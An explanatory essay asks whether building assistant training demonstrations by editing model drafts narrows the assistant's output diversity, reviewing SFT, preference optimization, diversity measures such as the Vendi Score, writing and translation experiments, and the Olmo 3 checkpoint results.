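# Does writing demonstrations by editing model drafts harm AI assistants?

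## Edited model drafts and the argument that they do harm

An AI assistant is a language model that its developers have trained to answer people's requests. Part of that training is imitation of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. The developers show the model these pairs and adjust it until it tends to answer in the same way. People used to write demonstrations from scratch, and some still do, but many demonstrations now begin as an existing model's answer, which a person then corrects. This practice is called draft editing here.

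Laboratories have adopted draft editing because it saves work and removes errors. But people who correct the same draft may hand back nearly the same text, when they would probably have written different answers on their own. An assistant trained on such texts might become more uniform, and perhaps worse as a result. Judging that possibility requires knowing where demonstrations enter the training, what editors do to a draft, and what it means for two answers to differ.

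### From a base model to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may produce "Canberra", or it may produce four more quiz questions, since quiz questions often come in lists.

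Demonstrations are used in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. For each token of the example answer, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, known as the cross-entropy loss. The prompt's tokens carry no penalty. Training lowers the total penalty, which makes the demonstration's words more probable and other words less probable, including the words of equally good answers that nobody wrote down.

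Preference optimization instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human judgement about which is better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of such pairs, two different models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators independently recorded which answer they preferred and how strongly. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those from a copy of the model saved before this stage, which discourages the model from changing too much. Meta ran SFT followed by DPO in six rounds and sampled new answers from its latest models each time, so patterns in one version's answers could end up in the next version's training data.

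In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from a mechanical check. For programming tasks, the company Cohere scored each answer by the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) it passed, and gave −1 to answers with no valid code (*Command A*, 2025). Cohere's algorithm learned from stored answers, while other versions of RL have the model generate new ones during training. Both kinds usually start from a model that has already learned from demonstrations.

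### What editors do to a draft

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an unusually full account of draft editing. It describes a dataset for which more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries commented on model answers and edited them. The prompts came from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, two models from a varied pool each wrote an answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable next token. A model therefore writes practically the same draft every time it gets the same prompt, so variety among the drafts has to come from using different models.

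Three to five annotators then wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, starting with a fixed sentence that rated it on a scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The team kept only the feedback of the three annotators whose ratings agreed most, because outliers in the early batches tended to be mistaken. Separate people then edited the answer based on that feedback. The team left out answers that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, because editors could improve them little, and answers rated not helpful, because editors would have had to rewrite them from scratch. The resulting data cover edits to 14,461 answers.

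Wang and colleagues state that the edits keep most of the draft's tokens. Length is a poor guide to content, but the average for general questions hardly changed, from 1,715 characters to 1,749. Code grew by 782 characters, probably because editors added comments and handled cases that the draft had missed. When the team used the edits to teach a model to edit, the model returned the draft unchanged about 30% of the time after SFT, even when the feedback named clear faults. Their explanation is that copying predicts most of the tokens in a human edit correctly, so the model could lower its loss by learning to copy. They needed RL to correct this.

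Editors also had a reason to overlook problems. Some early edits ignored the feedback and followed the editor's own opinion, and when the researchers inspected these disagreements, they mostly sided with the people who had written the feedback. They guessed that editors avoid finding problems that would take a long time to fix, whereas people who only write feedback don't have to fix what they find.

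*HelpSteer3* used its edits to train an editing model, so it is not a direct case of an assistant trained on edited drafts. The team then paired the editing model with one that gives feedback, and used the answers this system generated as demonstrations for ordinary assistants. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. This is evidence of quality but not of diversity, because the evaluation used only the most probable answer to each prompt, and a model that had lost all its variety could have scored just as well.

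Cohere's practice is closer to the case at issue. For instruction-following, a model writes two answers at different temperatures and an annotator rates both. If one answer is better but falls short of the top rating, the annotator improves it, and these rewrites become the SFT demonstrations. For complex tasks in languages other than English, Cohere combined edited model answers with answers written by people. According to *Command A*, editing helped increase the quantity of data and manual work helped develop high-quality data, which suggests that Cohere did not treat the two as interchangeable.

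For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers, then encouraged them to edit the one they chose or tell the model how to revise it. Part of the preference data therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top. The SFT data, however, consisted largely of model answers that no person had rewritten. One model produced 10 to 30 candidates, and a second model picked the best. For training on images, Meta did give annotators model drafts to start from, and it reports gains in the volume, efficiency and quality of the annotations.

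Projects outside the training of chat assistants give similar reasons for the method. *ImageInWords* (2024), a dataset of long image descriptions, had its annotators start from a machine-written caption to speed them up and to guarantee a minimum of quality and coverage. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes an annotation tool for models that handle images, with the stated aims of reducing human effort and keeping annotations consistent. Consistency is useful when the task is to draw a box around a bicycle, but the argument for harm concerns tasks in which it might be a loss. People also edit model drafts to make test material. For the benchmark in *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a strong model drafted reference answers and people corrected them.

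Instructions often limit how much editors may change. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts that people have revised, required its 25 expert editors to check facts, remove fabrications and improve the style, and recommended that they change 20% to 40% of the answer. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), annotators first wrote a critique of an answer and could then change only what the critique named. Rules like these are designed to keep most of the draft's text, and they probably keep its plan too.

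### The three premises of the argument for harm

The argument that draft editing harms assistants needs three claims to hold together:

1. Editing narrows the demonstrations: people who edit drafts produce answers that are more alike than the answers they would have written from scratch.
2. Narrow demonstrations narrow the assistant: a model that learns from them gives less varied answers than it would have given after training on the more varied set.
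3. A narrower assistant is worse at something that matters.

Each claim has some support. *HelpSteer3* indicates that editors keep most of a draft, and cross-entropy loss pushes probability towards whatever the demonstrations contain. An assistant with one metaphor for time is of limited use to a poet. But any one of the claims can be false while the other two are true, and the argument then fails, at least for the task in question.

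Whether editing model drafts narrows the range of demonstrations depends on the alternative. Drafts from seventeen models, the number used in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, might vary more than the work of a few writers following one style guide. Writers who are supposed to start from scratch may also consult a chatbot, which the firms that recruited annotators for *HelpSteer3* took measures to prevent. At a laboratory with a pipeline like Meta's, the realistic alternative to an edited draft may be the same draft unedited, in which case human corrections would add variety. The worry makes most sense when edited drafts are compared with independent human writing, and experiments on writers would have to test whether the edited drafts are less varied.

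Even if editing model drafts makes the demonstrations less varied, it may have little effect on the variety of the assistant's answers. Edited answers may be a small share of the data. A base model has learned from a very wide range of text, and a modest amount of SFT might leave it able to produce much of that range. Alternatively, preference optimization and RL might reduce the variety of answers so much that the variety of the demonstrations hardly matters. Draft editing would then be only a minor cause of the lost variety.

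A loss of diversity is not always harmful, because some variety is error, yet the claim about harm is the one people most easily take for granted. If a model asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra in nine answers out of ten and Sydney in the tenth, training that removes Sydney makes its answers less diverse but better. This part of a fall in diversity can be called quality filtering. Residual narrowing is the fall in diversity that remains when only good answers are compared. Only residual narrowing supports the argument for harm, and even then the argument needs evidence that the lost answers were useful.

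*HelpSteer3* illustrates a further difficulty: editing is seldom the only step that shapes a dataset. The team also discarded feedback from annotators who disagreed with the majority. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it dropped prompts on which even the three annotators who agreed most were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed a point. This filtering is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it also removes some of the questions on which thoughtful people differ, and it would do so even if humans had written every answer from scratch. Anyone who finds such a dataset narrow must therefore separate the effect of the filtering from the effect of the editing before blaming the drafts.

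### Four prompts, and what it means for answers to differ

Consider four requests to an assistant:

- "What is the capital of Australia?"
- "How many divisors does 196 have?"
- "Write a metaphor involving time."
- "Is it wrong to eat meat?"

The question about the capital has one correct answer. The question about divisors also has one, 9, but there is more than one way to find it. One can list the divisors (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98, 196), or factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). The metaphor has no correct answer and indefinitely many good ones. Reasonable people hold opposed views on eating meat, and an assistant could do justice to those views in more than one sense.

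If an assistant answers each request 16 times, its diversity within a prompt, or response diversity, is how much the 16 answers to one request differ. Its diversity across prompts is how much its answers to different requests, such as those about Australia and meat, differ in features like tone or layout. A model can give the same metaphor every time and still answer the four requests in four quite different styles, or it can give 16 distinct metaphors that all begin with the same cheerful exclamation.

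The distinction matters for demonstrations because a training set often has only one example answer per prompt. Someone reading through such a set can easily spot similarities between answers to different prompts, but can't see how similar several answers to the same prompt would be. Meta's engineers found many similarities across prompts in their early, mostly model-written data, including too many emojis and exclamation points, and they rebalanced the number of answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry". To observe narrowing within a prompt, a researcher has to collect several demonstrations for the same request, some edited and some written from scratch.

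It also matters which differences count. The simplest measure compares words. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines vocabulary diversity as 1 minus the fraction of the distinct words in two answers that appear in both. "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" have one word in common out of six, which gives a diversity of 0.83. Changing Canberra to Sydney in the full sentence leaves five words in common out of seven, which gives a diversity of 0.29. The harmless change of phrasing therefore scores nearly three times as high as the change from a right answer to a wrong one.

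Embedding distance is meant to compare what two texts mean rather than how they are worded. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text. Treated as vectors, the embeddings of texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

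Distances apply to pairs. For a whole set of answers researchers often use the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022) and which adapts an idea from ecology. A forest with ten species, one of which accounts for nearly every tree, is less diverse than the bare count suggests, so ecologists compute an effective number of species. To do the same for n answers, one fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every answer to every other, where identical answers have similarity 1, and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result (numbers that summarise how the table's entries group together) are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like the shares of species in a forest. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

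VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

It runs from 1, when all answers are the same, to n, when no answer resembles any other, as *VendiRL* (2025) spells out.

If a set of 16 metaphors for time contains eight copies of a sentence about a river and eight of a sentence about a thief, and the similarity between the two sentences is set to 0, the similarity table has two eight-by-eight blocks of ones and zeros elsewhere. Each block has one eigenvalue of 8, and the rest are 0. Dividing by 16 gives two eigenvalues of ½, whose entropy is log 2, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2, meaning two effectively distinct answers. A theorem in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) covers the general case, in which the eigenvalues correspond to how common each distinct item is. With 15 copies of the river sentence and one of the thief sentence, they are 15/16 and 1/16, and the score falls to about 1.26.

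A Vendi Score means little unless one knows the similarity function behind it. Two sentences about time share a subject and a form, so an embedding model might well put their similarity at 0.9 instead of 0. The eigenvalues for the eight river metaphors and eight thief metaphors then become 0.95 and 0.05, and the score drops from 2 to about 1.22, although a reader still sees two metaphors. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, notes that the computation can grow with the cube of the number of texts, which is a practical limit for a training set but not for 16 answers.

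### Which differences users notice

The argument for harm requires a loss of functional diversity, meaning differences that a user would find meaningful for the task. Embeddings do not account for the task, so Jain and colleagues, most of them at Meta, sort requests into eight types and define what counts as a real difference for each. They order the types roughly by how verifiable the answers are.

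| Type of task | Example | Can one check the answer? | What counts as a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Yes | None wanted |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Yes, several are right | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice. | Yes, several are right | A different option |
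| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Yes | A different method |
| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | Partly | A different solution or method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Partly | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | No | Different creative elements, such as tone, genre or theme |
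| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | No | A different view or perspective |

The capital of Australia belongs in the top row and the ethics of eating meat in the bottom one. The metaphor request is creative writing and also comes from Jain and colleagues, who found that three commercial models repeatedly used rivers in their answers under ordinary sampling. If two answers to a task in the top row really differ, at least one of them is wrong. One of the paper's examples concerns a software prize, for which one answer names Apache Hadoop as the winner and another names the Eclipse Project. A high count of functionally different answers is therefore a good sign for some types of task and a bad sign for others.

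The researchers count the different answers in a set by having a language model judge whether each pair is equivalent, linking the equivalent ones, and counting the separate clusters. This procedure tends to give low counts because if the judge equates metaphor A with B, and B with C, all three form one cluster, even if it judges A and C to be quite different.

Jain and colleagues tested whether people judge answers to be different in the same way as the definitions for the eight task types. They asked 22 professional data labellers, in two groups of 11, to mark 105 pairs of answers as same or different. One group was asked only whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other group also saw the definition for the type of task. The majority verdicts of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people seem to apply something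 like these definitions without having read them. The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the verdicts of the group that had seen no definitions. Language models given the definitions had correlations between 0.90 and 0.94, while embedding distance had 0.78 and vocabulary diversity 0.63 (the paper's introduction gives 0.81 and 0.67 for the last two).

The study is small. Its 105 pairs include only 15 for each type of task, built from five prompts, so the perfect correlations reported for several types are each based on 15 verdicts. Every answer came from one model, GPT-4o, and the researchers chose short ones to save the annotators' time. They left out problems with one solution and several methods because some annotators could not follow the mathematics, so there are no human verdicts for checking whether a model can distinguish, for example, two ways of counting the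 divisors of 196. Annotators agreed least on creative writing, on 74% of labels, and there embedding distance (0.79) did better than two of the three language-model judges. A measured loss of variety is therefore less certain in metaphors for time than in, say, the countries a model names, even though the argument for harm is most plausible for metaphors.

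## Whether editing a draft narrows what people write

Testing the first premise requires comparing people who write alone with people who start from a model's text, using the same prompts. The most detailed evidence comes from an essay experiment that gave writers suggestions rather than whole drafts.

### Essays written with a model's suggestions

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers through the freelance site Upwork to write 300 argumentative essays, averaging about 375 words. The essays answered ten questions that the *New York Times* had set for students, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. For each question, the writers as a group produced ten essays without help, ten with GPT-3, a base model, and ten with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each writer worked in all three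 conditions, in random order and on a different question each time, so differences between the conditions are unlikely to come from differences between the writers.

When a writer pressed the Tab key, the model offered five continuations of the text so far, each up to 30 tokens long. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but did not have to accept any. They asked about nine times and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. InstructGPT wrote 32% of the characters in the finished essays it was used for, and GPT-3 wrote 36%. The researchers set both models to temperature 0.9 to favour variety.

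To compare ideas rather than phrasing, the researchers had another language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They compared the lists using Rouge-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. Essays on the same question had an average similarity of 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT score was significantly higher than the score for people writing alone.

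The rise from 0.1536 to 0.1660 is about 8%, but the size of that percentage depends on the measure, because any two English texts share some words and the scale has no natural zero. On BertScore, an embedding-based measure, the same key points rise from 0.6305 to 0.6437, or 2%. Counting distinct points is easier to interpret. The researchers grouped key points that closely resembled each other and divided the number of groups by the number of points. At one similarity threshold, this share fell from 94.1% for solo essays to 87.7% with InstructGPT. With about 690 points per condition, that is roughly 45 fewer distinct points, and the redundant share rose from 5.9% to 12.3%. At the loosest threshold, the redundant share rose only from 45.7% to 50.6%. A reader probably wouldn't notice the difference from two of these essays, but might after reading all hundred.

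The statistical evidence is also somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. The main test treats the 100 essay scores in each condition as independent, but each score is an essay's average similarity to others on the same question, so scores for the same question overlap. Most writers also contributed several essays to each condition. But InstructGPT had the highest median similarity on seven of the ten questions, and the fall in distinct points held up in a test that reshuffled essays between conditions 1,000 times. These results make the direction of the effect believable, though its size is uncertain.

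Padmakumar and He rated ten essays from each condition and found no clear difference in relevance, grammar or depth. Depth averaged 3.95 for solo essays and 3.80 for those written with InstructGPT. These ratings give no sign that the missing points were simply bad ones, though ten essays per condition are too few to rule that out. Some of the repetition was harmless, since many of the five-word phrases that recurred most often with InstructGPT, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", merely restated the question.

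The platform recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the model's text from the writer's. InstructGPT's five suggestions had an average similarity to one another of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. The writers' own phrases followed the same pattern in all three conditions, and the key points they contributed were about as similar with one model as with the other. The researchers did not compare these points with those in solo essays, because an assisted essay contains only some of the points its writer would have made alone. The extra similarity therefore came mainly from the model's text, and seeing the suggestions did not noticeably make people write more like each other. If the same holds for draft editing, the effect should depend heavily on how much of the draft the editors keep.

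### When the model writes first

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to draft editing in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*. They recruited 379 participants through the online platform Prolific. Each wrote 200 to 250 words, either an argumentative essay on one of three statements or a story based on one of three prompts. Some wrote on their own. In the "human-primary" condition, participants wrote the text and could have ChatGPT polish it, with ChatGPT instructed to add nothing new. In the "AI-primary" condition, ChatGPT wrote a complete first version, and participants could then request changes, copy any part of the result and rewrite it by hand.

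The researchers converted each article into an embedding and measured its average distance from the other articles on the same topic and its distance from the nearest one. AI-primary essays were less diverse than independent or human-primary essays on both measures (p < 0.001 for every comparison). The evidence that AI-primary stories were less diverse than independent ones was weaker (p = 0.021 and 0.043). Human-primary articles were not significantly less diverse than independent ones for either essays or stories.

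Li and colleagues plot the diversity scores in a chart but print only the p-values, which depend on the number of articles as well as the size of the effect. They do report how unique participants thought their own articles were. After adjustment for differences such as age and writing confidence, people who wrote essays in the AI-primary condition rated their essays' uniqueness 0.79 points lower than independent writers did. These ratings are impressions, not measurements of similarity, but the difference is considerable for a five-point scale.

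The removal of grammar and spelling errors can't account for the loss of diversity. ChatGPT reduced these errors by 2.9 per essay when it polished a person's text (the human-primary condition) and by 2.6 when it wrote first, but only the essays it had started became more alike. Diversity seems to depend on who decides what the text will contain.

The experiment's one serious weakness is that participants chose how to write. Each could take $3 to write alone or a random sum between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with help. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help offered (196 people could choose the AI-primary condition and 183 the human-primary one), but not whether people took it. Those with little confidence in their writing valued ChatGPT's help more, so they were probably overrepresented among people who started from its drafts. If less confident writers tend to produce conventional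 articles anyway, they would explain part of the fall in diversity. The researchers adjusted most of their other results for confidence, but not the comparison of diversity between the groups.

Participants also had little reason to improve a passable draft. Apart from a $2 bonus for the best-rated tenth of articles, they earned the same however much they changed, and the AI-primary condition saved essay writers nearly four minutes. Annotators might revise more thoroughly if a laboratory reviews their work, or less if they are told to keep most of the draft.

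### What editors leave in a translation

Professional translators were correcting machine output, or post-editing, well before chat assistants existed. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared the lexical variety of post-edited translations and translations from scratch, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Post-edited text had less variety than translations from scratch in all six comparisons, by 1.2% to 4.8%. Raw machine output had 2.9% to 10.9% less than translations from scratch. Editors evidently restored some of the lost variety, closing 30% to 81% of the gap in the five comparisons where the raw and edited translations came from the same systems.

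In two of the three datasets, the edited and from-scratch translations differ in more than the editing. In one, professionals did the editing, while the translators who worked from scratch included volunteers. In the other, the source texts were themselves translations from Czech, and the people translating from scratch worked from the Czech originals. The set of Chinese news translated into English has neither problem and has the largest gap, 4.8%.

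Toral cites two 2017 studies that reached different conclusions. In *Translationese and post-editese*, Daems, De Clercq and Macken reported that neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 features could tell post-edited Dutch news from news translated from scratch. In *Why translation is difficult*, Carl and Schaeffer examined several professionals' versions of the same text and found the post-edited ones more literal and less varied in vocabulary. These findings need not conflict, because a gap of a few per cent across a large body of text may be invisible in any one article.

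A more basic limit of the translation evidence, however, is that Toral's ratio measures the variety of words within a body of text, whereas the premise concerns how similar different people's answers are. He left measuring the overlap between several post-edited versions of one text to future work. The source text also determines most of a translation's content, so the lost variety is mainly in wording. In technical translation this may not be a loss, since readers want each part to have the same name throughout.

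One of Toral's results suggests that better drafts won't solve the problem. Neural translation systems had outperformed the older statistical ones, yet post-edited neural drafts were less varied than post-edited statistical drafts. For German, lexical variety was 4.2% lower than in translation from scratch with neural drafts and 3.5% lower with statistical ones. For French, it was 1.9% and 0.7% lower. Toral attributes this to translation systems favouring the solutions that were most frequent in their training data. A system can become more accurate and still have this tendency.

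### The dose of a draft

These experiments differ in how much model text reached the final version, and the instructions given to editors don't reliably show how much did. *Beemo*'s editors changed 70% of an answer on average, well above the recommended 20% to 40%. They reported that the range was hard to keep to and that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing it. The project also discarded drafts that needed no edits or needed major improvement, so the 70% covers only the drafts in between.

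A model's draft can still shape an answer after heavy editing. The benchmark's creators observed that the core content of an answer stayed the same even when editors changed most of its text. For example, an editor can rephrase every sentence of a passage that compares time to a river and still keep the comparison. Answer lengths also suggest that the drafts influenced the edited versions. For the same prompts, answers people wrote themselves averaged 153 tokens and drafts averaged 216, while edited versions averaged 184, about halfway between.

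How much of a draft survives editing also depends on the draft's quality. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated English documents into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting output from Google Translate or mBART-50. Translators into Dutch and Italian left about 25% of Google Translate's sentences unchanged, while translators into Ukrainian and Vietnamese left only 3%. Google Translate scored better than mBART-50 on automatic measures of quality, and translators edited its output less in every language.

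The time savings followed a similar pattern. Google's drafts raised the typical speed of translation by 119% for Dutch but by only 32% for Vietnamese. Sarti and colleagues did not measure diversity, but their results suggest a trade-off. Draft editing tends to save the most labour where people change the draft least, so a laboratory has the strongest financial reason to use it where the final text keeps the most of the model's wording.

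A rough calculation shows how much the dose could matter. If a third of each of two essays comes from a model, then about 1/3 × 1/3, or one ninth, of all comparisons between their passages pair model text with model text. If four fifths of each comes from the model, as it would for an editor who changed only 20% of a draft, the proportion is 16/25, or 64%. Suppose that these pairings are the only source of extra similarity, which roughly fits the finding that people's own text did not change. The rise in similarity then grows with the square of the surviving share s:

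rise(s) ≈ 8% × (s ÷ 1/3)²

For s = 4/5 this gives about 46%, and for s = 0.3, the share that would survive a 70% edit, it gives about 6%. Neither number is a forecast, because Rouge-L does not average neatly over passages and ideas do not survive editing at the same rate as words. But the calculation shows why a modest effect at a dose of one third is weak evidence about the effect of lightly edited drafts.

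Whether annotators receive the same draft also matters. In the essay experiment they never did, because the model continued each writer's own text and chose its words partly at random. If five annotators edit copies of one draft, only their edits can make their answers differ. Much the same is true if one model generates a draft for each of them at temperature 0, because the drafts will be nearly identical. If each prompt gets only one demonstration, no two annotators edit the same draft, but all the drafts may share one model's habits, such as a preferred structure or a stock objection.

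The effect depends on the kind of model. GPT-3 raised the Rouge-L similarity of key points only a third as much as InstructGPT did, and its increase could easily be due to chance. Key points written with GPT-3 were slightly less similar than those of solo writers when measured by BertScore. This is evidence against the idea that all machine text narrows writing. But it offers little reassurance about draft editing in practice, because base models seldom produce usable answers and developers draft with tuned ones. All ten models that wrote *Beemo*'s drafts had been tuned to follow instructions. The essay experiment also tested only one model of each kind, in 2023, and later tuned models may offer suggestions that are either more or less varied.

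### Cases that strain the premise

On some prompts, editing has almost nothing to narrow. Ten competent people asked for the capital of Australia will all write Canberra, with or without a draft. Editing might make their sentences more alike, but it can't remove a difference that a user would care about. A correct draft may also prevent someone from answering Sydney, but that only removes an error. A wrong draft is more troubling because editors who all miss the same fault will repeat it, whereas people writing alone tend to make different mistakes.

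Edited solutions could also lose nearly all their variety in method while every answer remained correct, so comparing answers would not reveal the loss. For example, if a draft counts the divisors of 196 by listing them, an editor has no reason to switch to prime factors.

A draft can also make answers more alike while widening the range of ideas across the set. Suppose four people answer whether it is wrong to eat meat. Writing alone, all four would discuss animal suffering and one other point. Two would add climate, one health and one tradition, so the set would cover four points. Suppose they instead edit a draft that discusses animal suffering and the spread of antibiotic resistance on farms, a point none of them would have raised. If they leave its content alone, the set covers only those two points. If each keeps both points and adds the one they would have raised anyway, the set covers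 five, although any two answers share at least two of their three points. Measures of similarity between pairs of answers would show narrowing in both cases.

Whether a model's text narrows or broadens what people write depends on whether they add to it or let it replace what they would have written. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, replacement seems to have been more common. Essays written with InstructGPT contained about as many key points as those written without it, but fewer of the points across the whole set were distinct. The model may well have introduced some ideas that nobody would have had alone, but not enough to make up for the repetition. Annotators told to add whatever a draft had missed might do better.

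If people who are supposed to write from scratch secretly consult a chatbot, their answers become more alike, and an experiment that treats them as unaided will underestimate how much editing narrows what people write. Padmakumar and He asked writers not to paste text into the text editor and logged their keystrokes, which makes cheating laborious but not impossible. Sarti and colleagues told their translators not to use outside translation engines.

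If writers covertly use chatbots, supposedly unaided demonstrations could be less varied than edited model drafts. Suppose 30% of the supposedly unaided writers secretly rely on the same popular chatbot. About 9% of all pairs of answers to a prompt will then consist of two texts from that chatbot. If annotators openly edit drafts drawn evenly from seventeen models, only about 6% of pairs will start from the same model. This comparison overstates the variety of the edited set, because every answer in it starts from a model's draft and different models can have the same habits, such as comparing time to a river.

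## Whether narrow demonstrations make a narrow assistant

Similar demonstrations may make an assistant's answers similar, but not necessarily. The mathematics of SFT gives a reason to expect this effect, and a study of open models found that SFT on broader data left a model's answers more diverse. But other experiments found that much of the uniformity comes from the base model, which would make the demonstrations a smaller part of the cause.

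### Why SFT copies the spread of its data

Imagine that a large group of people answer the request "Write a metaphor involving time", and that a share p(y) of them give the answer y. The model gives that answer with probability q(y). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties on the tokens add up to −log q(y). Averaged over all the demonstrations, the cross-entropy loss is

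L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

which one can rewrite as

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum is the entropy of the demonstrations, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, so the sum of p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] is at most the sum of q(y) − p(y), which can't exceed 0. The divergence equals 0 only when q and p are the same, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as people did.

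Suppose 90% of people compare time to a river and 10% to a thief. A model that matches these proportions has a loss of 0.33. A model that chooses each half the time has a loss of 0.69, and one that says "river" 99% of the time has a loss of 0.47. So in principle, SFT discourages a model from being either narrower or more varied than its data.

The same result applies when a model drafts its own demonstrations. At temperature 1, a model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. If nobody edits those samples, they already follow the model's own distribution, so on average SFT doesn't change the model. But imitating drafts written at temperature 0, like those in *HelpSteer3*, makes the model's most likely answer even more likely.

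Most training sets, however, have only one answer per prompt. The share p(y) is then 1 for that answer and 0 for every other, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability 1. Taken literally, the derivation predicts no response diversity on the training prompts, whether people wrote the demonstrations from scratch or edited model drafts.

In practice developers stop training well before that point, and users mostly send prompts that the model has never seen. The variety of its answers then depends on how it generalizes from other prompts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 requests for metaphors, each on a different subject and each with one answer. People writing from scratch use an image of water in 15% of their answers, while people editing drafts keep one in 60% of theirs. If nothing in a prompt indicates which image its writer chose, the model's best prediction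 for a new subject is a water image with the same probability as in its data, 15% or 60%. So when training answers to different prompts resemble each other, the model's repeated answers to a single prompt can too.

The effect also depends on what share of the demonstrations are edited drafts. If a tenth of the 1,000 metaphors are edited drafts, the overall share of water images is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15%, or 19.5%, close to the 15% for writing from scratch.

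Text from models is easier for models to predict. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of fine-tuning data, measures this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next token is as hard as picking among seven equally likely ones. Human answers had a median perplexity of 7.04 for a smaller Llama model and 5.44 for a larger one, while the models' own answers had 1.32 and 1.21. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliar phrasing and mistakes rather than from a wider range of things to say. Even so, words kept from a model's draft probably expose a model to fewer alternatives than words a person chose.

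### What SFT did to Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage. The 13 checkpoints they studied have about 7 billion parameters each and come from one base model.

The Think line learned from about 2.3 million examples in which two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned step by step before answering. A teacher is a model whose answers another model learns to imitate. The Instruct line learned from about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, drawn from a broader set of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and RL. The developers trained six more models by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT.

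The researchers tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, with 164 to 817 prompts per task, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between the 16 final answers, after deleting any written reasoning. SFT on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity, while the Instruct model after SFT was 38% less diverse than the base model.

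The table gives the results by type of task. If a row covers several tasks, its figures are simple averages of the paper's results for those tasks.

| Type of task | Lost after SFT, Think | Lost after SFT, Instruct | Kept at the end, Think | Kept at the end, Instruct | Kept after RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (3 tasks) | 68% | 27% | 33% | 34% | 86% |
| Mathematics (3) | 58% | 19% | 45% | 45% | 94% |
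| Programming (3) | 68% | 48% | 32% | 24% | 101% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (1) | 66% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 99% |
| General requests (3) | 51% | 53% | 51% | 38% | 86% |
| Stories (1) | 56% | 49% | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Contested values (1) | 75% | 65% | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| All 15 tasks | 62% | 38% | 38% | 34% | 93% |

On average, the model with the narrower sources was less diverse after SFT, as the cross-entropy argument predicts. The difference did not last, because DPO removed another 23 points from the Instruct line and only 4 from the Think line. After RL, both had little more than a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues explain this by how DPO works. When a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to it, so DPO has little to shift. A model with more varied answers has more unusual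 ones for DPO to suppress. In this experiment, the breadth of the demonstrations affected when the models lost diversity much more than how much they had left at the end.

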